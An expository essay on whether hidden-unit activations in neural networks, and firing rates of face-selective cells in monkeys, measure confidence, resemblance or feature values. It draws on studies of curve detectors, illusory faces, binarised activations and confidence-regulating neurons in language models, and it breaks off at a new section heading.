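Degree of membership applies to categories with vague borders. In an ordinary set, an item is either in or out. In 1965, Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which an item can belong to any degree from 0 to 1. A realistic drawing might belong to the set of faces to degree 0.9, and two dots above a line to degree 0.6. The viewer already knows everything about the dots and the line, so more information would not move the 0.6 towards 0 or 1.

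Degrees of membership also follow different arithmetic from probabilities. In Zadeh's standard rules, "not" subtracts the degree from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger.

| Statement | Degree of membership | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is a face | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It is not a face | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It is a face and not a face | 0.4 | 0 |
| It is a face or not a face | 0.6 | 1 |

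The middle column makes sense for the two dots and the line, which are partly a face, but not for the blurred oval, which is either a face or a lampshade.

Probability can also change while the other three quantities stay the same. If a viewer learns that a portrait comes from a waxworks museum's catalogue, they should become much less confident that it shows a living person, even though the image has not changed.

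### Estimates of quantities in vision systems

Hinton and Sejnowski pointed out in 1983 that computer vision programs already used numbers in both ways. Some programs made discrete decisions, such as which kind of three-dimensional edge a line depicts, and the numbers they adjusted were probabilities. Others looked for the most likely values of continuous physical quantities, such as the orientation of a surface, and the numbers they adjusted were estimates of those values. Hinton and Sejnowski knew of no system that combined both kinds of decision and was guaranteed to find the best interpretation.

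A program might store a tilt of 54 degrees, out of a possible 90, as 0.6. This number is a proportion of the maximum tilt, not a probability of 60 per cent. The estimate may be uncertain, but a single number can't also express how uncertain it is, so 0.6 could be a careful measurement or a rough guess.

ReLU units can pass on the intensity of light faithfully, as Nair and Hinton (2010) explain in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. If the units have no biases and every pixel becomes twice as bright, the weighted input to each unit in the first layer doubles. Units with negative input stay off, and the activations of the others double. The next layer then receives doubled inputs, so the same thing happens in every later layer. A face unit at 0.6 would rise to 1.2 for the same face in the same place. Units that can only be on or off lack this property.

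Nair and Hinton built a network that judged whether two photographs showed the same person. It compared the two lists of hidden activations by the angle between them, which depends on their proportions and not on their overall size. Brightening one photograph scaled all its activations by the same factor, so the answer didn't change.

Most networks do have biases, and in those networks brightness still affects activations, but not proportionally. In the first example of a face unit, three senders together contributed 2.15 and the bias was −1.3, for an output of 0.70. If the senders are ReLU units without biases, doubling the brightness raises the weighted input to 4.3 − 1.3 = 3.0 and the output to 0.95. Anyone who read the output as confidence would conclude that the network had become much more confident that a face was present.

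Nair and Hinton also connect the ReLU to on-off units. They imagine infinitely many copies of one such unit, with the same weights but with biases lower by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If the original has a weighted input of *x*, the expected number of copies that are on is very close to ln(1 + e^*x*), a smoothed version of the ReLU. At *x* = 7, about seven copies are on. Each copy has a probability of being on, but the total measures the strength of the input, because each copy has a higher threshold than the last. The extra information seems useful. On pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, their best network with noisy ReLU units misclassified 15.2 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 18.7 per cent for their best network with on-off units.

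### One response with several possible causes

Vision researchers have long dealt with a similar ambiguity. A photon's wavelength affects how likely a cone cell in the retina is to absorb it, but once the photon is absorbed, its effect is the same at any wavelength. Suppose a cone absorbs 10 per cent of the green photons that reach it and 5 per cent of the red ones. The cone absorbs 100 photons from a flash of 1,000 green photons and 100 from a flash of 2,000 red ones, so it responds identically to both.

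The physiologist W. A. H. Rushton called this the principle of univariance. A photoreceptor's response can only go up or down, so it isn't possible to tell from the response alone whether the wavelength or the intensity of the light has changed. The visual system can tell by comparing the responses of different types of cone. If another type absorbs 4 per cent of the green photons and 8 per cent of the red ones, it absorbs 40 from the green flash and 160 from the red. People whose only working photoreceptors are rods, which are all of one type, can't make this comparison, so they can't tell colour from brightness.

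A hidden unit also combines many inputs into one number. If the face unit's activation drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the light may have dimmed, the person may have put on a scarf or turned away, or a dog may have replaced the person. The activation alone can't show which happened.

Experiments on monkeys have shown the same thing in single brain cells. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) describes each face as a point in a many-dimensional space and reports that a face-selective cell's firing rate is proportional to the face's position along a single axis. With only two dimensions, such a cell might fire at a rate of 3*x* + 4*y*. A face at *x* = 2, *y* = 1 and a very different one at *x* = −2, *y* = 4 would both give 10. The researchers used this principle to construct drastically different faces, and single cells responded identically to them.

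Univariance doesn't rule out the confidence reading, because a correct probability doesn't reveal its cause either. A well-informed observer could be 0.6 confident that a concept is present in one picture because of blur and in another because of poor light, and the number alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases. But univariance does mean that a single activation value can't settle the question. Researchers have to vary the possible causes one at a time and see whether the activation changes when the probability doesn't.

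### Curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of this kind on artificial units, examined ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. Each unit responds most to curves at a particular orientation, and its activation falls gradually as the curve rotates. As one unit's response fades, another's grows, so together they cover nearly all orientations. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference to their activations, so these units avoid some of the confusions described above.

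Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches into four groups by hand, without seeing how strongly they had activated the unit under study. Patches with strong activations mostly contained clear curves at the right orientation. Weaker activations often came from imperfect curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle. Values near zero came mainly from straight lines and patches without a curve. The most negative weighted inputs, which the ReLU turns into 0, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

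In photographs, resemblance and probability are hard to separate. Weak activations came from less perfect curves, but they also came more often from patches where Cammarata had seen no curve. Some of those patches contained faint curves that he had missed. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation.

Drawings separate the two better, because whoever draws a curve knows exactly what it is. Cammarata and colleagues generated curves of every orientation and many radii, and the activation still tended to fall as a curve turned away from the preferred orientation. Straight edges, which are like curves with an infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. Angles also produced a partial response, which grew as the experimenters rounded the corner into an arc.

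When a clearly drawn curve rotates by 20 degrees, the unit's activation should stay high if it is confidence that there is a curve, and drop almost to zero if it is confidence in a curve at one exact orientation. Confidence should decline gradually only if the unit's inputs could not distinguish the two orientations. That may be true of very small rotations, but it is hard to believe of larger ones, which the neighbouring curve units register clearly. Resemblance to a preferred curve explains the gradual decline more simply.

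Even so, the unit doesn't measure resemblance as people judge it. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average).

### Images that excite a unit more than any photograph

Some of the drawn curves raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Researchers can also generate a strong stimulus automatically, using feature visualization. A program starts with random pixels, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, makes the changes that increase it, and repeats the process many times. When Cammarata and colleagues applied this method to the curve units, it always produced curves, even when they also optimized for variety.

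Such images are a problem for the confidence reading because confidence has a maximum. If a clear portrait already makes a face practically certain, an artificial image that triples the activation can't make it three times as certain. The activation could instead represent log odds, which have no upper limit. But if the portrait gives 10 and the artificial image gives 30, the chance of error would be about one in 22,000 for the portrait and one in 10 trillion for the artificial image, and no training set is large enough to justify the second figure. A template match can explain the higher activation, since an image can contain exactly the pattern that the weights favour, at a higher contrast than any real object.

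Face-selective cells in monkeys show a milder form of this effect. *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?* reports an experiment that randomly varied the brightness of each region in face-like collages. In half of the cells, the response ranged from nothing to more than the response to a real face. It depended mainly on which regions were brighter than others, for example whether the nose was brighter than the left eye.

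### Face cells and the shape of a face

The brain recordings are useful because experimenters have varied the faces they show to monkeys much more systematically than those they show to most artificial units. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) used brain scans to locate a small region called the middle face patch in three macaques. They recorded from 286 single cells there and found that 94 per cent were face-selective.

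They showed 66 of the cells real faces, cartoon faces, separate parts of cartoon faces and other objects. The table gives the average responses.

| Picture | Response compared with real faces |
|---|---|
| Real faces | 100% |
| Cartoon faces | 83% |
| Parts of cartoon faces | 24% |
| Other objects | 17% |

If the responses measured confidence, these figures would mean that a cartoon was 83 per cent as likely to be a face as a photograph of a face was. The figures fit resemblance better, but they are averages of responses that varied a lot. All but one of the cells responded more to at least one cartoon than to one of the real faces.

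Freiwald and colleagues divided a cartoon face into seven parts, such as the hair, the outline and the irises, and recorded how 33 cells responded to all 128 combinations. Each cell responded directly to between one and four parts. On average, the response to the whole face was only 42 per cent of the sum of the responses to its parts. The two would be roughly equal if the firing rate measured the amount of a face in view. Many cells reached their maximum rate for several incomplete faces as well as for the complete one, so a cell of this kind might respond fully to the half-hidden face in the thought experiment.

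In their largest experiment, every picture was a complete cartoon face. The experimenters varied 19 features, such as the distance between the eyes, over 11 steps each. Of 272 cells, 90 per cent responded to at least one feature, and these cells responded to 2.8 features on average. Of the response curves, 62 per cent peaked at an extreme value of the feature, and many rose steadily from one extreme to the other.

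Some of the extreme faces had eyes that almost merged, and others had proportions that no living primate has. If a cell fires most for such a face, its firing rate can't represent the probability that a natural face is present. Freiwald and colleagues conclude that these cells "measure feature dimensions", and that a low firing rate is as informative as a high one. If the rate rises with the distance between the eyes, a low rate means that the eyes are close together, not that the presence of a face is doubtful.

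Removing the rest of the face did, however, weaken the responses. When the experimenters varied a single feature on its own, 14 of 49 cells no longer responded to the changes. In the others, the response curves kept a similar shape, but the feature changed the firing rate less than half as much. The average firing rate also fell, from 14.7 to 9.3 impulses a second. The firing rate therefore depended on both the feature's measurement and whether the rest of the face was present, and we can't separate the two effects from a single rate.

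Viewing angle also affects how strongly a cell responds. According to *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, 64 per cent of face-selective cells responded most to a three-quarter view, although a front view leaves no doubt that a face is present.

### Do artificial face units behave like face cells?

In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) repeated four of the monkey experiments on artificial networks. Their main network had learned to identify people from photographs. They selected the face-selective units in each layer and tested these units on the same kinds of pictures the monkeys had seen.

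As with face cells, most units in every layer had ramp-shaped responses to the features of cartoon faces, with their highest and lowest values at the extremes of a feature's range. The objection to reading a face cell's firing rate as confidence therefore also applies to many artificial face units. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* describes another model, in which each face unit responded to between one and nine of the 19 features.

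Size had less effect in later layers. In the last layer that Raman and Hosoya tested, faces produced a higher average response than objects at every size. A small, distant face is therefore more likely to produce a misleadingly low value in an early layer than in a late one.

However, when the experimenters varied the brightness of 11 parts of a face, most of the artificial units responded to contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part, whereas cells in the monkeys' middle face patch responded mainly to contrasts around the eyes and nose. No single layer reproduced all the properties of that patch, although the later layers matched a patch further forward in the brain reasonably well. The monkey results therefore show what a face-selective response can measure, but they don't establish what any particular artificial unit measures.

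### Illusory faces

People often see faces in electrical sockets, handbags and the fronts of cars. These illusory faces are a good test because they resemble faces but aren't faces. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without them. They recorded from 371 sites in the central and anterior areas of the temporal lobe.

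Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces than to the matching objects, by an average of 0.3 standard deviations in the central area and 0.53 in the anterior one. The more strongly a site favoured real faces over objects, the more it tended to favour illusory ones, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.61.

This could mean that the cells measure how face-like a picture looks, so Sharma and colleagues compared the responses with people's ratings of 200 illusory faces, from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). On average, the ratings explained almost none of the variation in a single face-selective site's responses in the central area, and about 2 per cent in the anterior area. Combining all the sites in each area raised these figures only slightly, to 2.5 and 6.7 per cent respectively.

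The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and either rearranged the quarters or showed them separately. The table shows how much of the preference for illusory faces over matching objects remained, as a share of the preference for intact pictures.

| Change to the pictures | Central area | Anterior area | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters rearranged | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| Only the quarters with the "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 16% |

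People need the whole arrangement to see a face, but most of the cells' preference came from the parts that served as eyes, which are ordinary holes, knobs or lamps when seen alone. Sharma and colleagues could predict a site's preference for illusory faces from its responses to ordinary objects, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76. The resemblance the sites responded to was to their own preferred patterns, not to what a person would call a face.

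Other work suggests the same. *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues) found that a cell's graded responses to hundreds of non-face objects predicted how face-selective it was. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) notes that face cells respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes. A partial response to a clock need not mean that anything in the brain treats the clock as a possible face.

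### Evidence for something closer to confidence

Resemblance doesn't explain every result. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two face-selective areas in two macaques viewing complex natural scenes. The cells responded to faces and to places where a body indicated a face should be, even when something else was there. Bodies don't look like faces, but they make a face nearby more probable, so a cell that signalled confidence might respond this way. The result isn't decisive, because a cell could respond to a body shape below a certain point in the scene without combining the evidence in the right proportions. A cell that signalled the correct probability would also respond less once the object in the face's place was clearly visible.

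Timing may explain some of the conflicting results. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches while macaques looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They used an image-recognition network to describe each picture by 60 numbers. For each cell, they calculated the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which firing increased, separately for faces and for objects.

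Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the directions for faces and objects were roughly aligned, and both pointed towards the region where faces lie. This would help to distinguish faces from other things. After about 100 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed while the direction for objects stayed the same. In the middle face patch, 62 per cent of the cells clearly reversed their response to the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to finer details, making it easier to tell from their activity which face the monkey was seeing.

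The same firing rate can therefore mean different things at 80 and 130 milliseconds. Only the early response could plausibly be confidence that a face is present, and even that might be a general resemblance to faces. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, Grace Lindsay of New York University says that findings like these are evidence against defining a cell by a fixed response to particular stimuli. An ordinary image-recognition network processes each picture in a single pass, so each unit has only one value to interpret.

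### When resemblance is good evidence of a face

A defender of the confidence reading can accept most of this and still point out that things that look like faces usually are faces. If a unit measures resemblance to a face, its activation is therefore evidence that a face is present. Under some conditions, applying a sigmoid to the activation gives exactly the right probability that one is present.

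Suppose that resemblance scores follow a bell curve for faces, with an average of 0.7, and another for other pictures, with an average of 0.3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.15, and half of the pictures are faces. The log odds of a face are then

(0.7 − 0.3) / 0.15² × (score − 0.5) = 17.8 × (score − 0.5)

A sigmoid unit with a weight of 17.8 and a bias of −8.9 would perform this conversion perfectly. It would convert a resemblance score of 0.6 to a probability of 0.86, so the two differ even in this favourable case.

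The conversion also depends on how much the scores vary. In the last column of the next table, the averages are the same, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for faces and 0.2 for other pictures, which perhaps vary more because they include masks, dolls and caricatures.

| Resemblance score | Probability of a face if both groups vary equally | If other pictures vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
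| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | Above 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | Above 0.999 | 0.16 |

With unequal variation, the probability rises until the score reaches about 0.83 and then falls. Real faces rarely score as high as 1.2, so a picture that does is more likely to be a caricature or an image designed to strongly activate the unit. No single sigmoid of the score can reproduce this rise and fall, because a sigmoid never changes direction.

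Resemblance also fails as evidence when something else regularly produces the same pattern. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens at the edge of an object, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, so the activation is useful evidence of an edge. But the units also respond to changes of texture where there is no edge. Conversely, a face can be present when the image shows little that resembles one, as when a person turns away or covers most of their face with a hand.

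The choice of pictures can remove the connection between resemblance and probability. *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* describes illusory faces as a natural error of the face-detection system. Such errors are rare enough in daily life that resemblance remains a good guide to whether a face is present. But in a set of only illusory faces, like the 100 pictures that Sharma and colleagues showed their monkeys, the correct probability of a real face is 0 however strongly a unit responds.

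## What later layers do with a partial activation

When a hidden sigmoid unit outputs 0.7, the next unit receives 0.7 times the connection's weight and passes on another graded value rather than a yes or no. An image classifier gives a definite answer only at the end, when a program picks the class with the highest output.

Multiplying an activation of 0.7 by a weight seems sensible whether 0.7 means that a face is probably present or that 70 per cent of a face is visible. Under the first reading, it gives a probable face less influence than a certain one. A better test of that reading is to compare the receiving unit's output with the answer probability theory gives for an uncertain input.

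### An uncertain pair of eyes

The eye-and-mouth unit outputs 0.82 when both signals are on and 0.11 for a mouth alone. Suppose that the mouth is clearly visible but the eye region is blurred, and that the probability of eyes is 0.5 once all the evidence, including the mouth, has been counted. The correct probability of a face is the average of the two cases:

(0.5 × 0.816) + (0.5 × 0.110) = 0.46

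If the face unit receives 0.5 from the eye unit instead, its weighted input is

−4.75 + (0.5 × 3.58) + 2.66 = −0.30

and the sigmoid turns this into 0.43. The weighted input is exactly halfway between its values with and without eyes, 1.49 and −2.09, so up to that point the network has averaged correctly. The error comes from the sigmoid. Because the curve bends, its value at the halfway point differs from the average of its values at the two ends.

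The gap is small here, but it grows when the weight is large and the two cases fall on differently curved parts of the sigmoid. The next table shows four receiving units, each with an input of 0.5.

| Receiving unit | Output without eyes | Output with eyes | Correct average | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, bias 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Face unit, mouth present | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
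| Face unit, mouth absent | 0.009 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Weight 10, bias −2 | 0.12 | Above 0.999 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

In the last row, an even chance of eyes has almost the same effect as certainty. With a ReLU unit, it can instead have the same effect as no eyes. If the weight is 4 and the bias is −2, the unit outputs 0 without eyes and 2 with them, which average to 1, but an input of 0.5 gives 0. If the weighted input plus the bias is positive both with and without eyes, an input of 0.5 gives exactly the average output.

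The error is larger if the eye unit's 0.5 doesn't account for the mouth. This is usual in a layered network, where units in the same layer don't receive one another's signals. A visible mouth makes a face more likely, and most faces have visible eyes, so in the invented collection the mouth should raise the probability of eyes from 0.5 to 0.72. The correct probability of a face is then 0.62, but the face unit still outputs 0.43.

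These weights were right for signals that are either on or off. Training fits weights to the graded values a network produces, so it might find better ones for common inputs. However, correct averaging requires the output to rise linearly with the probability of eyes. A single sigmoid can't do that exactly, though adding hidden units can bring the output closer to a straight line.

### An undecided unit and a certain answer

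Uncertainty in a hidden unit doesn't always make the final answer uncertain. Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2018), in *Adaptive Learning with Binary Neurons*, give an example using hidden units that output only +1 or −1. Each unit divides the space of possible inputs with a straight line, and outputs +1 on one side and −1 on the other. For a single unit, they suggest measuring confidence by an input's distance from the line, since a small change could move a nearby input to the other side.

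In their example, three lines divide a plane into six regions, each with its own combination of hidden outputs. Take an input that lies just on the negative side of line 1. If the three units output (−, +, +), crossing the line would change the class, so the classification is uncertain. If they output (−, +, −), crossing the line gives (+, +, −), which belongs to the same class. The first unit is equally close to changing its output in both cases, but that uncertainty affects the classification only in the first case. Similarly, a network may be unable to distinguish whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog and still classify it with certainty as an animal.

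The reverse can also happen. Before the third unit was added, some inputs from both classes produced the same combination of outputs from the first two units. An input could lie far from both lines, so that neither unit was partially activated, and those outputs would still not determine its class.

Torres-Moreno and Gordon add that the same difficulty affects reading the outputs of networks trained by backpropagation as probabilities. That seems too pessimistic, because Richard and Lippmann's proof covers networks with hidden layers, and training on labels can adjust the output unit's weights to reflect which partial hidden activations matter. The difficulty does apply to estimating the confidence of an answer by adding up the apparent confidences of the hidden units.

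### Replacing graded values with on and off

If later layers use the difference between 0.55 and 0.99, removing it should make the network worse. Researchers have tested this by replacing each hidden value above 0 with 1 or another fixed value and leaving the zeros unchanged.

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained a new linear classifier on the activations of each layer they tested in a version of AlexNet, to recognise 20 kinds of object. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 when, for every kind of object, the classifier ranks all the pictures that contain it above all the pictures that don't.

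| Layer | Units above 0 | Score with graded values | Score with on/off values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| 3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Keeping only whether each unit was on or off caused the greatest loss in the first layer, probably because nearly all its units were on for any picture, so knowing that a unit was on conveyed little. There was almost no loss in the last two layers. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the size of a response is "largely unimportant".

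Their experiment shows that the on/off pattern contains enough information for a new classifier, but not that the network's own later layers ignore the graded values. *SHADE* (2018) comes closer to testing this. It reports replacing the ReLU in one layer of a trained network with an on/off function, then retraining only the layers above it. Accuracy fell very little whichever layer was changed, but the retraining allowed the later layers to adapt.

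Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, gave all the active units in a layer the same value, scaled to suit that layer, and ran the rest of the network without retraining it. In a small network that classified photographs into ten categories, accuracy stayed close to the original when they changed the last convolutional layer but dropped when they changed intermediate layers. A much larger network trained on ImageNet also kept much of its accuracy when they changed a late layer, but results varied across the earlier layers. The later layers of these networks therefore depended on graded values from the middle of the network, though those values did not necessarily represent confidence.

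Networks can also learn to work with on/off values from the start. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) reports no loss when only the last layer was made binary and a modest loss when all layers were. Park, Kim and colleagues obtained a similar result with current networks in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026). During training, they used a steep but smooth activation function in the last layer before the classifier, then replaced it with a step afterwards. One such network scored 80.8 per cent on a set of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 80.0 per cent for the ordinary version. When they trained networks with steps in every layer, those of one general type reached at most 57.6 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for an ordinary network of that type, although this comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate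 experiments. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) applies on/off values to features extracted from language models.

Park and colleagues also checked whether ordinary graded units are effectively yes-or-no detectors. In their binary network, most units were on for nearly all pictures of deer or for nearly none. They then converted an ordinary network's values to 0 or 1, choosing each threshold so that the overall share of ones matched the binary network's. The ordinary network's units were much less consistent across pictures of deer.

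All these studies measured accuracy or ranking, which can hide a change in confidence. If the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.60 but still has the highest output, accuracy doesn't change. A large layer can also represent degrees through the number of active units, as in Nair and Hinton's copies of a unit with different biases. The small drops in performance in late layers are good evidence that choosing a class there seldom requires the exact activation of each unit, but weak evidence about whether the network uses those activations to set its confidence.

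### What it takes to function as confidence

The confidence reading requires the rest of the network to use the activation as confidence, so it needs a functional test. Some models of perception show what such use looks like. In Karl Friston's 2005 model of the brain, which Kiefer (2017) discusses in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, one set of numbers represents quantities in the world, and separate numbers represent their precision. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is high when an estimate is reliable.

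Suppose that such a system expects a face to be 2 metres away, with a precision of 1, and its senses indicate 3 metres, with a precision of 4. The combined estimate is

[(1 × 2) + (4 × 3)] / (1 + 4) = 2.8 metres

If fog reduces the precision of the senses to 1, the estimate becomes 2.5 metres. The precision works as confidence because it determines how much influence an estimate has, whatever distance the estimate gives. The system also stores the distance in a unit's activity, but the distance is not a confidence. So a system can reason correctly under uncertainty even if some of its units' activations are not probabilities.

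Kiefer argues that perception in models like this is inference in the ordinary sense. He takes inference to be a change of view that tends to preserve truth, and that need not be conscious or use sentence-like structures. His clearest example is Hinton and Sejnowski's network of two-state units. He also notes that everyday psychology defines attitudes such as belief by their function, without specifying which brain states perform it. On this view, an early visual response could qualify as a kind of belief if it had the right function.

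The philosopher Nico Orlandi objects that the states leading up to a percept are only detectors or biases, which respond to their immediate causes and don't model anything distant or absent. Kiefer replies that a state can get its meaning from its place in a larger structure that mirrors the world's, as a mark on a map does. The same system may also use these states in imagery and dreams, when their usual causes are absent.

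Kiefer also considers the objection that his account is trivial because almost any set of interacting variables could be interpreted as propositions. He answers that the mirroring requirement excludes some systems and "may even rule out simple feedforward systems". That could exclude the face unit, since most image classifiers are feedforward, meaning that signals run only from the pixels to the answer. Kiefer's argument therefore supports the confidence reading best for networks that settle on an interpretation by exchanging signals in both directions, as Hinton and Sejnowski's does.

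He suggests that people who neglect base rates may be reasoning correctly about a problem in which the base rate is one half. A badly calibrated face unit could be excused in the same way, which makes the worry harder to dismiss. A researcher therefore has to specify the statement and the collection of pictures before checking the unit's calibration.

### Changing a unit and watching the output

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns the idea of a functional role into a testable criterion. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or manipulating that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. If a unit represents cat heads, for example, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising cats.

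Freiesleben argues that the best-known evidence for single-unit concepts addresses only the first condition, and not very well. Images generated to excite a unit vary with the starting point and settings of the procedure, and people tend to look for familiar things in them. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares the region where a unit is most active with the region people have marked as showing a concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. He points out that the method accepts scores as low as 0.04, and that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3.

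The same method linked up to 37 units in one network to aeroplanes. In a follow-up study that removed units, accuracy on a class dropped by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. These results don't support Freiesleben's inference that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm. The other 36 might compensate for the loss of one, but nothing similar would remain after the loss of all 37. Agrawal and colleagues found that some concepts need many more units than others. Layer 5 of their network had 256 filters (groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different places). A single filter gave half of the full performance on people, and 15 gave 90 per cent. Reaching the same levels for sofas took 25 and 100 filters.

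A unit that meets both of Freiesleben's conditions might still represent an amount or a plain yes or no, rather than confidence. Testing for confidence requires setting the unit to several values while holding the other units constant. Suppose that, given the other evidence in a picture, the probability that it shows a person should be 0.9 if there is a face and 0.2 if there isn't. The table shows what a calibrated "person" output would be for two ways later layers could use the face unit.

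| Value given to the face unit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers use it as a probability | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Later layers use it as yes or no, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the output doesn't change, either later layers don't use the unit for this answer or other units supply the same information. A steady rise like the one in the first row would support the confidence reading but not establish it, because a person might also be more likely to be present when more of a face is visible. Checking another output could distinguish the two readings. If lowering the face unit's activation increases the network's estimate of how far away the person is, later layers are probably using the activation as a measure of size, since doubt about whether there is a face is no particular reason to expect a greater distance.

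Interventions can also mislead. Setting the face unit to 0.7 while leaving the eye and mouth units at 0 creates a combination that real pictures may never produce, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally operates. It is safer to use values and combinations that occur in real pictures. Even then, an intervention shows only how later layers use the number, not whether it is calibrated.

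### Confidence in a concept and confidence in the answer

A network can be very confident in its answer because it is confident that a concept is absent. If a calibrated face unit outputs 0.05, the answer "no face" has a probability of 0.95. For a yes-or-no question, if the unit outputs *p*, confidence in the answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

| Probability of a face | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
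|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the better answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In a collection with equal numbers of these three kinds of picture, the correlation between the two rows is exactly zero. So a unit that detects faces perfectly could appear unrelated to the network's confidence in its answer.

Some units in language models affect the model's confidence in its answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the model is less confident, these probabilities are spread over more tokens and their entropy is higher. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that adjust this spread. One kind, token frequency neurons, moves the probabilities towards or away from how common each token is in general, and a less confident model tends to stay closer to those frequencies.

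Entropy neurons work less directly, by adding activity in directions that have almost no effect of their own on the tokens' scores. The model then rescales its total activity to a standard size, so the extra activity shrinks everything else, including the differences between the scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 without changing their order. A high activation in such a neuron can therefore make the model less certain.

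*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, lowered the entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the prediction error by only 0.1 per cent. This is good evidence that these neurons mainly regulate certainty. They may do other things too, since *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing them affected whether a model relied on its prompt or on knowledge from training, and did so more than removing random neurons. In either case, the activation is not a probability that some concept is present in the input. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also distinguishes adjusting the certainty of an output from working out how confident to be while producing an answer.

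The number of active neurons may also reflect confidence in an answer. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write 64 solutions to each problem from a mathematics competition. They counted a neuron as active if its contribution to a chosen token exceeded a threshold, regardless of by how much. Solutions with more active neurons tended to have higher entropy, and correct solutions activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that successful solutions involve less trial and error.

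Counting active neurons helped on only some tasks. On two years of competition problems, choosing the solution with the fewest active neurons gave 85.0 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 74.6 per cent over all 64 solutions. With the same model, this rule did worse than the average on all three programming tests, scoring 92.7 against 96.0 per cent on one. The number of active neurons is at best a rough sign of whether an answer is right, and it does not show what any single neuron detects.

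In a 2026 study of crop images, Dalal and colleagues used the correlation between a neuron's activation and the network's prediction confidence to decide which neurons to examine. In each layer, they discarded the quarter of neurons whose activations varied least, kept the 100 with the strongest correlation, and then chose the 50 of these that varied most. They ignored the sign of the correlation, so a neuron could qualify even if it became less active as the network became more confident.

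The distinction is especially important here because the pictures were small patches, 20 pixels on each side, and most contained little or nothing of the plant the network was supposed to classify. On one dataset, networks in an earlier study had still classified such patches correctly 86 to 92 per cent of the time, where guessing evenly between the two classes would give 50 per cent. Unequal class sizes explained part of this kind of result. A neuron's activation could therefore be closely tied to confidence in the label "weed" because the neuron responds to a soil texture, even in a patch with no weed. When Dalal and colleagues described what each neuron responded to, they again left out patches with intermediate activations.

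## Units whose activation strength means different things

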